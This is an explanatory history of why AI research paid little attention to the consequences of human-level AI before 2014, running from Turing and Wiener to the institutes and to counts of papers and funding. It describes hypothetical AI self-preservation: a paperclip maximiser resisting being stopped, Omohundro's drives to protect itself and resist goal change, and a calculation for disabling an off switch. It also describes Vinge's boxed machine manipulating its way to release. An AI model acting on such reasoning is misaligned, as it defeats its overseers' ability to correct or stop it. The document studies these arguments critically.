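# Why AI research gave little attention to the consequences of human-level AI before 2014

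## The goal of human-level AI and the question of what follows

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds. The name dates from August 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer study at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they proposed that ten men work for two months. They based the study on the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve the kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

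That aim does not confine the machine to one job. The four proposers listed seven aspects of the problem: computer programming, language, networks of artificial neurons, a theory of how much calculation a problem needs, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write the programs, and they worried less about slow machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018), in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, points out that the proposers neither defined intelligence nor argued that a machine could have it. They did write that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and that this deserved study. None of the seven items concerns what the world would be like once such a machine existed.

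The workshop took place in the summer of 1956. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a philosopher's book about what might come after human-level AI, describes how the field has since alternated between confidence and disappointment. The first five periods below follow that account. An AI winter is a period when funding and confidence in AI fall sharply after expectations are not met.

| Period | Rough dates | What happened |
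|---|---|---|
| Founding | 1956 to the mid-1970s | Researchers wrote small programs to show that a machine could prove a theorem, solve a calculus problem or follow instructions about toy blocks |
| First AI winter | mid-1970s to about 1980 | Many projects could not make good on their promises, and funders withdrew |
| Expert systems | the 1980s | Japan put large sums into AI and other countries followed; programmers built hundreds of systems that drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists |
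| Second AI winter | late 1980s into the 1990s | The large systems proved costly and the small ones of little use; private investors shunned the name "artificial intelligence" |
| Statistical learning | the 1990s and 2000s | Programs that find patterns in data took over many jobs from hand-written rules |
| Deep learning | from the early 2010s | Researchers trained neural networks with many more layers than the two or three usual in the 1980s, on far faster computers |

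The word "deep" in the last row refers only to the number of layers in the network. As Brooks remarks, outsiders easily take it for a claim about depth of understanding.

### Narrow and human-level AI

Almost everything that came out of these periods was narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the late 1950s several experts had supposed that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because strong play seems to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and some idea of what the opponent is thinking. But a special-purpose algorithm on a fast enough processor could play well without most of these, and the resulting machine could do nothing except play chess.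 Bostrom judged in 2014 that essentially every AI system in use was narrow, including the Google search engine, which he thought arguably the greatest AI system yet built.

Human-level AI is a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Nobody had built one before 2014, but in 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a computer that would answer typed questions so well that the questioner would often take it for a person. On Brooks's reading, Turing believed that a machine could think as well as a human being by the year 2000, and that sixty programmers working for fifty years would be enough to achieve this.

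The phrase "human level" is ambiguous. In September 2014 the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online series of discussions of Bostrom's book, opened with a list of its possible meanings. It might describe a machine that matches a person at any price, or only one that costs no more than the person's wages. The machine might have to match people at paid work, or at everything a mind can do, including daydreaming. It's also unclear which people should set the standard. Because machines have uneven talents, one that was at least as good as a person at every mental skill would be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" machine might look more like a superhuman one. The expert surveys that Bostrom reports used a more definite standard, asking about a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human," which specifies the tasks but not the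 cost.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a later name for much the same goal, with an emphasis on breadth across tasks. A fairly small group of researchers adopted the term and has held an annual AGI conference since 2008.

Brooks objects to the inference that researchers who built narrow systems had narrow aims. He helped to found one of the main journals of computer vision, and he had watched the field split into planning, robotics, language processing and a couple of dozen other specialities. He writes that researchers spent years on simulated worlds of toy blocks because early computers had almost no way to sense or move anything real. In his view, "general intelligence has always been the goal." He is one participant speaking for thousands, and some of his seniors disagreed. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on AI since its early decades, complained that many colleagues had turned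 away from the general goal. If Brooks is right, the neglect of consequences is harder to explain, because a large profession would have spent sixty years on a project while rarely asking what would happen if it worked. Brooks's answer is that most researchers understood how far off the goal was.

### Two questions

The history so far mostly concerns how to make machines more capable. Work on capability means research on that question, including new methods, better programs and higher scores. Work on consequences means research on the separate question of what would happen if somebody reached the goal of human-level AI, and how people could make the outcome a good one.

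Researchers can make AI more capable without considering the consequences. Speech recognition, for example, was good enough by 2014 that Bostrom used it to draft fragments of *Superintelligence*. Many recognisers relied on hidden Markov models. These models treat an utterance as a sequence of speech sounds that the program cannot observe directly, each of which produces certain patterns in the audio signal with certain probabilities. The program estimates those probabilities from transcribed recordings, then searches for the words most likely to have produced a new recording. A researcher can try to improve a recogniser by collecting more recordings or modelling the sounds more finely, and can check the result by counting the words it gets wrong in new speech.

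Suppose a dictation program's errors fall from twenty words in a hundred to fifteen. This is real progress and makes dictation less of a chore, but it doesn't help anyone work out what a machine with a person's general abilities would do with them, or whether its makers could still correct it if they had made a mistake. A researcher could make improvements like this every year until retirement without needing an opinion on either question.

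Bostrom notes that many narrow AI systems contain parts, such as classifiers, planners and search algorithms, that might one day be used in a general system. A better classifier may therefore bring human-level AI slightly nearer, which makes the question of its consequences a little more urgent but does not help answer it.

A field can also be quite conscientious about failures in existing software and still have nothing to offer on what a human-level machine would do. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs on the US markets began rapidly selling to one another, and for some minutes about a trillion dollars of value disappeared. An automatic stop halted trading in the contract at the centre of the crash for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The engineers who designed that stop had done good safety work. Bostrom tells the story but calls it a digression, because the programs were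 not very intelligent and the threat they posed was fundamentally different from the one that concerns him.

Human-level AI raises a distinct question about consequences because progress may not stop there. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build an improved successor, which could build another, in a process Good called an "intelligence explosion." Bostrom uses the word superintelligence for the result, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. He had already given nearly the same definition in the 2009 Edge collection *What Will Change Everything?* He expects the step from human-level to superhuman machines to be short, but the argument for an explosion concerned machines that nobody had built, and many AI researchers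 doubted it.

The control problem is how to ensure that a machine more capable than people does what they want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, credits him with introducing the concept of existential risk in 2002.

### The claim made in 2014

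On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a textbook on AI. Prompted by a Hollywood film then in cinemas, they warned readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They argued that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

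At the end of the article, Hawking and colleagues complained that "little serious research is devoted to these issues" outside a handful of non-profit institutes. They named four: the Future of Life Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The version that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted a week later also described the institutes as "small". The article compares the situation to a superior alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that the aliens should call when they get here.

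Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the same year, and it became a best-seller. He directs the charge at the field's founders. They believed that human-level AI was close, he writes, but mostly didn't consider that machines might surpass that level, and they gave "no lip service—let alone serious thought" to the safety of what they were trying to build. He finds this astonishing even by the low standards of the time for judging new technology.

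Bostrom's statement is about the pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s, whereas the newspaper article describes the state of research in 2014. Bostrom qualifies his claim with "for the most part," which is necessary because Turing, Good and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had all raised the possibility that people might lose control of their machines. Neither statement covers the decades in between, when the field grew into a profession of many thousands, and the article gives no count of papers, researchers or money to support the word "little."

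Both also rest on a judgement about how much attention the subject deserved. Bostrom states his explicitly, arguing that an intelligence explosion would carry such large risks that people ought to examine it with the utmost seriousness even if they knew its probability to be moderately small. Readers who accept this will find the neglect scandalous, but those who think the probability negligible, or think that early study could have achieved nothing, may accept the same facts and see sensible priorities. Bostrom was hardly a disinterested judge of whether his own subject got enough attention, since he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the four bodies that the newspaper article names as exceptions, though that doesn't make him wrong.

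If the neglect was real, it needs an explanation, and four causes are the main candidates:

1. Early forecasts of human-level AI failed, and researchers who had learned to avoid talk of the general goal also stopped talking about what would follow from it.
2. Funding agencies and journals rewarded small gains on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with fixed data and a score, and nobody could score an answer to the question of consequences.
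3. Most researchers thought human-level AI so distant that their successors could deal with its consequences, and would know more when they did.
4. The subject belonged in the public mind to science fiction and futurism, and academics, as Bostrom told Khatchadourian, did not want colleagues to take them for cranks.

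## What had been written about success before 2014

Alan Turing told British radio listeners in 1951, four years before the Dartmouth proposal, that thinking machines would probably end up in charge. He made the point most bluntly in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a lecture for a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. Turing assumed for the sake of argument that people could build such machines. He expected them to surpass human abilities soon afterwards, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect "the machines to take control" sooner or later, citing the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had already imagined this.

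Turing also gave a talk on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), he mainly defended describing computers as brains, but he also considered what would happen if they came to think better than people do. He said that even if people kept them subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. He thought the danger was remote but should not be ignored.

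According to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004), a typical Third Programme talk reached around 90,000 people, many of them academics. Turing was the third of five computing pioneers to speak in the series, which repeatedly reassured listeners who had read about "electronic brains" in the newspapers. The mathematician Douglas Hartree told them that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly". He also quoted Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's planned computer, who held that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

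In January 1952 the BBC brought Turing together with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson to discuss whether the word "think" applied to machines at all (*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). Turing had argued that if machines could think, people should expect to lose control of them. Public debate was about whether machines could think, and the possibility of losing control of them attracted much less interest.

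### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed human control of machines in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959. The journal *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener began by rejecting the popular maxim that a machine can produce only what people put into it. People inferred from this maxim that a machine must always remain open to human correction. Wiener thought this inference was false and cited a checkers-playing program as evidence.

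The simplest such program scores each possible move. It measures a few features of the position, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also goes back over the games it has played, looks for the weights that best fit the games it won rather than those it lost or drew, and uses them in later play. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the features but not the weights, and he could not predict the program's tactics.

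This matters more because machines can work too fast for people to study what they are doing and step in. Wiener pointed out that people may understand a machine's methods only long after it has finished the job, and he compared this to a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. The machine doesn't have to be cleverer than a person for this to happen. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

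Wiener expected that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. The machines would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules with a policy that destroyed the country. He drew the general lesson from folk tales about magic that grants wishes too literally. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

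Wiener also saw a conflict between wanting a machine to be intelligent, so that it can help its owners, and wanting it to be subservient. He thought that nobody could have both completely, and gave the example of the clever Greek slave who must often have run the affairs of his duller Roman master. This conflict is close to what later writers call the control problem.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. The extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* restate the maxim Wiener had rejected, that apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer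 has specified. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel was right that a checkers program has no will of its own, but most of Wiener's examples don't require the machine to have one. The bottle factory ruins its owner by following his instructions. Samuel also conceded a good deal by allowing for "subsidiary intentions", because Wiener worried precisely that a machine could follow its maker's rules to a result that the maker did not foresee and would not have chosen. The two men could have agreed on every fact about the checkers program. They disagreed about whether writing the rules gives a programmer enough control over the results. For a checkers program it does, because the worst that can happen is a lost game.

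Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments (Samuel, 1981) on an older Wiener paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be "largely unjustified". He may have softened this before anyone else saw it. In his covering letter to the mathematician P. R. Masani, who had asked for the comments, Samuel said that he had revised them and had found it very difficult to differ so much from Wiener and still write a satisfactory review. He now argued from twenty years in which computers had done a great deal of good. That is fair evidence against Wiener's nearer-term fears, but weak evidence about learning machines with real power over the world, which hardly existed in 1981.

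A leading AI researcher wrote a considered reply to Wiener in the journal where Wiener had published, but few later writers got such a reply.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965 under the title *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in the annual *Advances in Computers*. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, reproduce the central passage. It has five steps:

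1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

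The third step follows from the first two. The fourth needs another assumption, because a machine that can design a better one may still find each further improvement harder than the last. If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the previous one, the total is *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which for any *r* below 1 never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*). With *r* at one half, all the later generations together add no more than the first one did. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't imply either case, and much of the later dispute about an intelligence explosion is over which one is true.

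The condition in the last step is odd. Good expected people to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they could rely on its answer only if it was already willing to help them, which is most of what they wanted to know. He did not dwell on this. He opened the paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early, so he was not urging anyone to stop. He did find it curious that people so seldom made the point about control outside science fiction.

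Good continued to write about the subject. In 1959 he had written that an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose, but nobody founded one in that decade. In 1982 he suggested that a machine might work out a general theory of ethics from many examples of ethical discussion and of conduct that people called ethical. Hardly anyone pursued this fairly modern research proposal at the time.

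Some of those who took up the theme in the 1980s were central figures in AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, warned in 1984 that people who let a powerful servant choose how to reach a goal may find out too late that it has misunderstood the goal. He thought the greatest risk came from programs designed to keep increasing their own power, because a little carelessness might be enough for the machine to put its own goals first. His examples included the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", both of which Wiener had used in 1960. Minsky published this as an afterword to *True Names*, a science-fiction novella by Vernor Vinge.

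Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, estimated in 1985 that ten years after the first human-level machine there might be ten thousand copies of it, with as much research capacity as the whole computer science community. In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, a critic of AI, conceded that if anyone built artificial intelligences, superintelligent ones might quickly follow and would create "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history". The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence but that people should build them anyway, because a culture that didn't keep growing would eventually succumb to some other disaster.

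These writers disagreed about whether to be afraid, but all of them took the possibility seriously. Bostrom's complaint that the founders gave no thought to safety is therefore a little too strong for Minsky, at least by 1984. But Minsky raised the subject in an afterword to a novella, and his colleagues could go on with their work without answering it. He and Moravec both had the standing to start a research group on the possibility, but neither did.

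### Jobs, and work unfit for computers

The public argument about automation in the 1960s was much larger, and mostly about employment. Wiener contributed to it too, in a preface of August 1963 that described unemployment from automation as a difficulty society already faced. The social scientist Donald Michael had named the subject the year before in *Cybernation* (Michael, 1962), using the word to mean the combination of automation and computers.

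In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution issued a statement on automation and unemployment. The journal Modern Age reported that it had thirty-four signers and was covered in more than five hundred American newspapers and magazines. The journal named fourteen signers, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, but none of those fourteen was an AI researcher. According to The New York Review of Books, the committee held that computers had made automation different in kind from earlier mechanisation, that technological change was speeding up, and that high unemployment already showed the result. The last claim did not hold up, since unemployment then fell below 5 per cent for the first time since 1957.

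The question of whether automation would cause unemployment did get a response. Congress set up a national commission on automation in 1964, which reported two years later, and social scientists and policymakers debated the subject at length (*Automation Anxiety*, The Wilson Quarterly). They could do this without believing in human-level AI, because the government already measured unemployment and machines of ordinary ability could cause it. The press sometimes raised the larger fear that machines would escape human control. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the October 1964 issue of the business magazine *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. But the committee's statement and the policy debate around it concerned people who might lose their wages to machines that stayed under their owners' control.

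Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to AI on different grounds. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. The program understood nothing, and he was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to use such programs for treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them. He thought that a judge or a therapist needs understanding and respect for another person that come from living a human life, and that a machine should not do either job even if it made the same decisions.

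Weizenbaum's argument applies even to machines that work as intended. Wiener would have been content with a machine that reliably pursued its owners' real purpose, but Weizenbaum would still have objected to some of those machines. His view offers a reason for restraint but doesn't help with the control problem.

AI researchers answered Weizenbaum angrily. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth four, reviewed his book in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum had attacked projects his colleagues were working on, including speech recognition, which he feared governments would use for surveillance. This helps explain why his book drew a reply when Good's machine had not. The book became a lasting reference in computer ethics, but that field mostly dealt with the responsible use of existing computers.

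### From Vinge to Joy

Vernor Vinge, who wrote *True Names*, was also a mathematician who taught computer science at San Diego State University. In 1993 he presented an essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which nobody can predict events. Burden and colleagues note that John von Neumann had used the word in a similar sense in the 1950s. Vinge built on Good's argument but was much less optimistic about where it led, and mentioned "the physical extinction of the human race" as a possible outcome.

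Vinge also gave a reason to doubt that people could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited communication with captors who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years to the prisoner, the prisoner could easily devise helpful advice that happened to lead to release. Wiener had already written about the difference in speed between people and machines, but in Vinge's example the machine uses that difference deliberately.

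Vinge's essay became famous among futurists. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, invited thirty-four people to comment on it, and thirteen did. The inventor Ray Kurzweil embraced the idea and later predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees also worried about human extinction, but he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues think his scepticism was perfectly reasonable, because neither the optimists nor the pessimists had a formal framework or observations to support their large claims.

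Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington treated the matter as an engineering problem in *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)*, published in 1994 in the proceedings of the main American AI conference. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being. Weld and Etzioni worked on software agents that planned a series of commands to reach a given goal. An agent told to free some disk space might delete files that its owner could never replace, because its goal did not rule that out.

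They asked how a programmer could define harm precisely, how an agent could avoid it without endless computation, and what the agent should do when avoiding harm conflicted with its orders. Part of their answer was to let users state conditions that the agent must never disturb, and others that it could disturb temporarily but had to restore afterwards. The planner then checked each step and its side effects against these conditions.

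Their agents were nowhere near human-level, and a list of protected conditions covers only the conditions someone thought of in advance. Even so, their work put Wiener's problem in a form that a graduate student could have worked on, with definitions and an algorithm. Only a few people responded to the call to arms. Diana Gordon, for instance, published *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* in 2000, on how to check quickly that an agent still obeys its constraints after learning something new. The weak response counts against the idea that researchers ignored the question only because nobody had made it technical.

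Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) ends with a short section titled "What if we do succeed?", after several hundred pages on methods. The section mentions possible good and bad outcomes and reaches no firm conclusion. The imbalance is understandable, because a textbook reports what a field knows, and the field knew little about this question. The book became the standard AI textbook, so a generation of AI researchers owned a book that raised the question.

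In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, so that one mistake or malicious act could spread without further human effort. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Joy was a prominent technologist with no obvious reason to dislike technology, and the article caused a great stir. Much of the argument that followed was about whether anyone could enforce this. The article gave readers who agreed with it something to oppose, but it didn't give them a research problem to work on, and Joy did not found a research programme on AI.

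### The institutes and the arguments they developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with two supporters, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. He had come to the subject through Vinge's fiction. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first aimed to build what Yudkowsky called "Friendly AI", a superintelligent machine whose actions would on the whole benefit humanity. Burden and colleagues describe how the institute gradually turned from hastening advanced AI to studying its dangers, though they cannot say exactly when.

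Yudkowsky's early proposal for such a machine's goal was "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine would try to work out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster, and would act where those wishes agreed. Wiener's genie would then grant the wish that people would have made on better reflection. The proposal leaves open how much agreement is enough and how to program the instruction. Yudkowsky intended it as a philosophy of design, and he has since called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete.

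Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including existential risks from AI. He had been writing about superintelligence since the late 1990s, mostly in small journals of philosophy and futures studies. An early paper, from 2003, contains his best-known example, which is similar to Wiener's bottle factory but involves a much more capable machine. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips.

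Burden and colleagues explain that asking the machine for only a million paperclips, followed by a safe shutdown, may not solve the problem. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. It can always raise the probability of success a little by counting again, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. Bostrom later argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If he is right, nobody can rely on a more intelligent machine to recognize that making paperclips is a poor goal.

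The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the most general version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he presented in 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He considered a system that chooses the actions it expects to serve its goal best. Whatever the goal is, the system will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps the same goal. It therefore has reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, even if nobody told it to do these things.

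A small calculation shows how resistance to shutdown can arise. Suppose a machine is certain to finish its task if left alone, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 90 per cent. If it can disable the switch with a one per cent risk of failure, its chance rises to 99 per cent. A system that only maximises its chance of success will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. Samuel had said that machines have only their programmers' intentions and others derived from them, and the intention to disable the switch is a derived one that a programmer would not want.

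The argument assumes a system that consistently maximises something. Burden and colleagues object that human beings do not obviously behave like this, so human-level intelligence can't require it. A machine with mixed habits and conflicting aims might show Omohundro's drives weakly or not at all. The argument therefore supports a conclusion about one important design for advanced AI, and extending that conclusion to every design would require further argument.

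Yudkowsky, a researcher without a degree, published his main academic statement in the same year, a chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection that Bostrom co-edited. He warned readers against imagining a machine with human motives, whether kind or rebellious, because human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. He also argued that an AI might go from unimpressive to overwhelming very quickly, which would leave no time to learn from mistakes. Hanson, an economist, disputed this in a long exchange on their shared blog in 2008. He expected progress to come more slowly and from many sources, with no single project getting far ahead of the others. Their exchange was one of the few sustained arguments about the fourth step in Good's reasoning.

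In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He split Good's argument into three claims: human-level AI will arrive, somewhat better AI will soon follow, and this will lead to AI far beyond the human level. He also made explicit an assumption that Good had left out, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He discussed how people might constrain such machines and offered some reasons why academics had avoided the subject. In 2012, the journal printed a large set of replies, several by AI researchers, including Drew McDermott, who rejected the argument, and Marcus Hutter. Good's argument had not received this kind of discussion in the forty-seven years since he made it.

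The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional body, convened a panel on long-term questions in 2008–09 but did not set up a continuing programme. The institutes did, and this was their main contribution. Wiener, Good and Minsky had each made the case and gone back to other work, and so few people replied or followed that later writers kept starting again from the same stories. Bostrom, by contrast, could develop Omohundro's drives into a general account of the intermediate goals that very different machines would share.

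The new programme had still produced little by academic standards. Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky and three collaborators worked on the mathematics of self-modifying machines but published almost none of it, partly because they feared it would speed up work on capability. In March 2012 the Singularity Institute had more peer-reviewed papers due out that year than it had published from 2001 through 2011.

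## How little attention there was, in papers, people, money and news

Several researchers have counted papers, budgets and newspaper articles on the consequences of AI. Their counts can be used to test the complaint that Hawking and his co-authors made in 2014, although most of the counts cover much besides human-level AI.

### Papers

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) made the most detailed count of research papers in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*. They collected 110,108 papers, 59,352 from six leading conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, and the rest from computing journals. They searched the titles for 28 words that suggest an ethical concern, such as "ethics", "privacy", "law", "security", "unemployment" and "humanity". They left out some candidates, including "control", because engineers often use them in another sense, and they removed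 irrelevant matches by hand.

For 2013, Prates and colleagues report eight matches across the six conferences: five at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, two at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and one at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. The two robotics conferences had none, and there is no figure for the sixth conference that year. The reported averages of matches per paper imply that the first three conferences published roughly 500, 250 and 330 papers. That gives eight matches in about 1,080 papers, or 0.7 per cent, though this is approximate because the averages are rounded. Over the whole period up to 2017, the four AI and machine learning conferences had 118 matches in 24,979 papers, or just under 0.5 per cent.

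Titles are a crude guide to what a paper discusses, but abstracts gave similar results. Matches for ethical terms in abstracts peaked at about 1 per hundred papers at AAAI and 0.4 per hundred at NIPS. Fashionable technical terms such as "deep learning" became much more common in titles from the early 2010s, but ethical terms showed no comparable rise.

The journal figures are harder to trust. One group of AI-related journals from the engineering body IEEE had 32 matches per hundred papers in 1992 and 8 per hundred in 2013. It is hard to believe that a third of the 1992 papers had an ethical theme. Many of the matches probably come from ordinary uses of words such as "law" and "society". Engineers, for example, call a formula for steering a machine a "control law".

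The list also contains no term for human-level AI, so Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine would not match it. Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* would match because of the word "law", and it is probably the single AAAI match for 1994. The count therefore includes a lot of work on privacy and security but misses some of the best-known papers on the consequences of human-level AI. It also leaves out workshops, where researchers may have discussed these subjects more freely than in the main programme.

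Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched by topic instead, with separate queries for subjects such as AI ethics, AI policy and value alignment (giving a machine goals that fit human values). They adjusted each query in Scopus, a database of academic literature, until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant. They then ran the same queries in two other databases, covering 1985 to 2019. Their query for AI ethics included "machine ethics", "friendly AI", and "superintelligence" together with "risk", so it could find the kind of academic work the institutes produced.

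Publications on AI ethics grew steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010. There was little work on AI policy until 2018, and AI safety research as a whole increased markedly from 2015. Academic interest in AI ethics was therefore already growing before *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, which is evidence against total neglect until then.

But Juric and colleagues don't adjust their paper counts for the growth of academic publishing, though they acknowledge that more outlets bring more papers. Their search could also easily miss older work that used other names for the same problems, because several of their terms, such as "reward hacking" and "interruptibility", are recent. A good deal of the work never reached a journal. People published it on blogs, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) often decided not to publish its work.

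### Money and people

Budgets give a narrower measure. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Farquhar added up spending by organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. For organisations that also did other work, he estimated the share that counted.

| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
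| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

In 2014 almost all of the money went to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Farquhar left out mainstream computer science that might turn out to be useful, such as verification (proving that a program meets its specification), because he had no good way to judge its relevance or find its budgets. His later figures depend on rough guesses about how much time researchers at companies spent on safety.

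MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists the institute's donations from March 2013 to February 2014, which add up to $1.66 million. A single gift of cryptocurrency, worth $525,000 when received, made up nearly a third of this. MIRI received nothing from grant-making bodies and had only begun applying to them in late 2013. When it asked its larger donors how they had first come across MIRI, 21 of about 35 named Yudkowsky's blog posts. By spring 2014 it had three full-time researchers.

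The Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2013, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell. That would pay for ten researchers if each cost $100,000 a year with overheads, and the institute also studied risks unrelated to AI. The Cambridge centre and the volunteer-run Future of Life Institute were too new in 2015 to have published budgets. GiveWell also thought that very little of the attention to risks from AI came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

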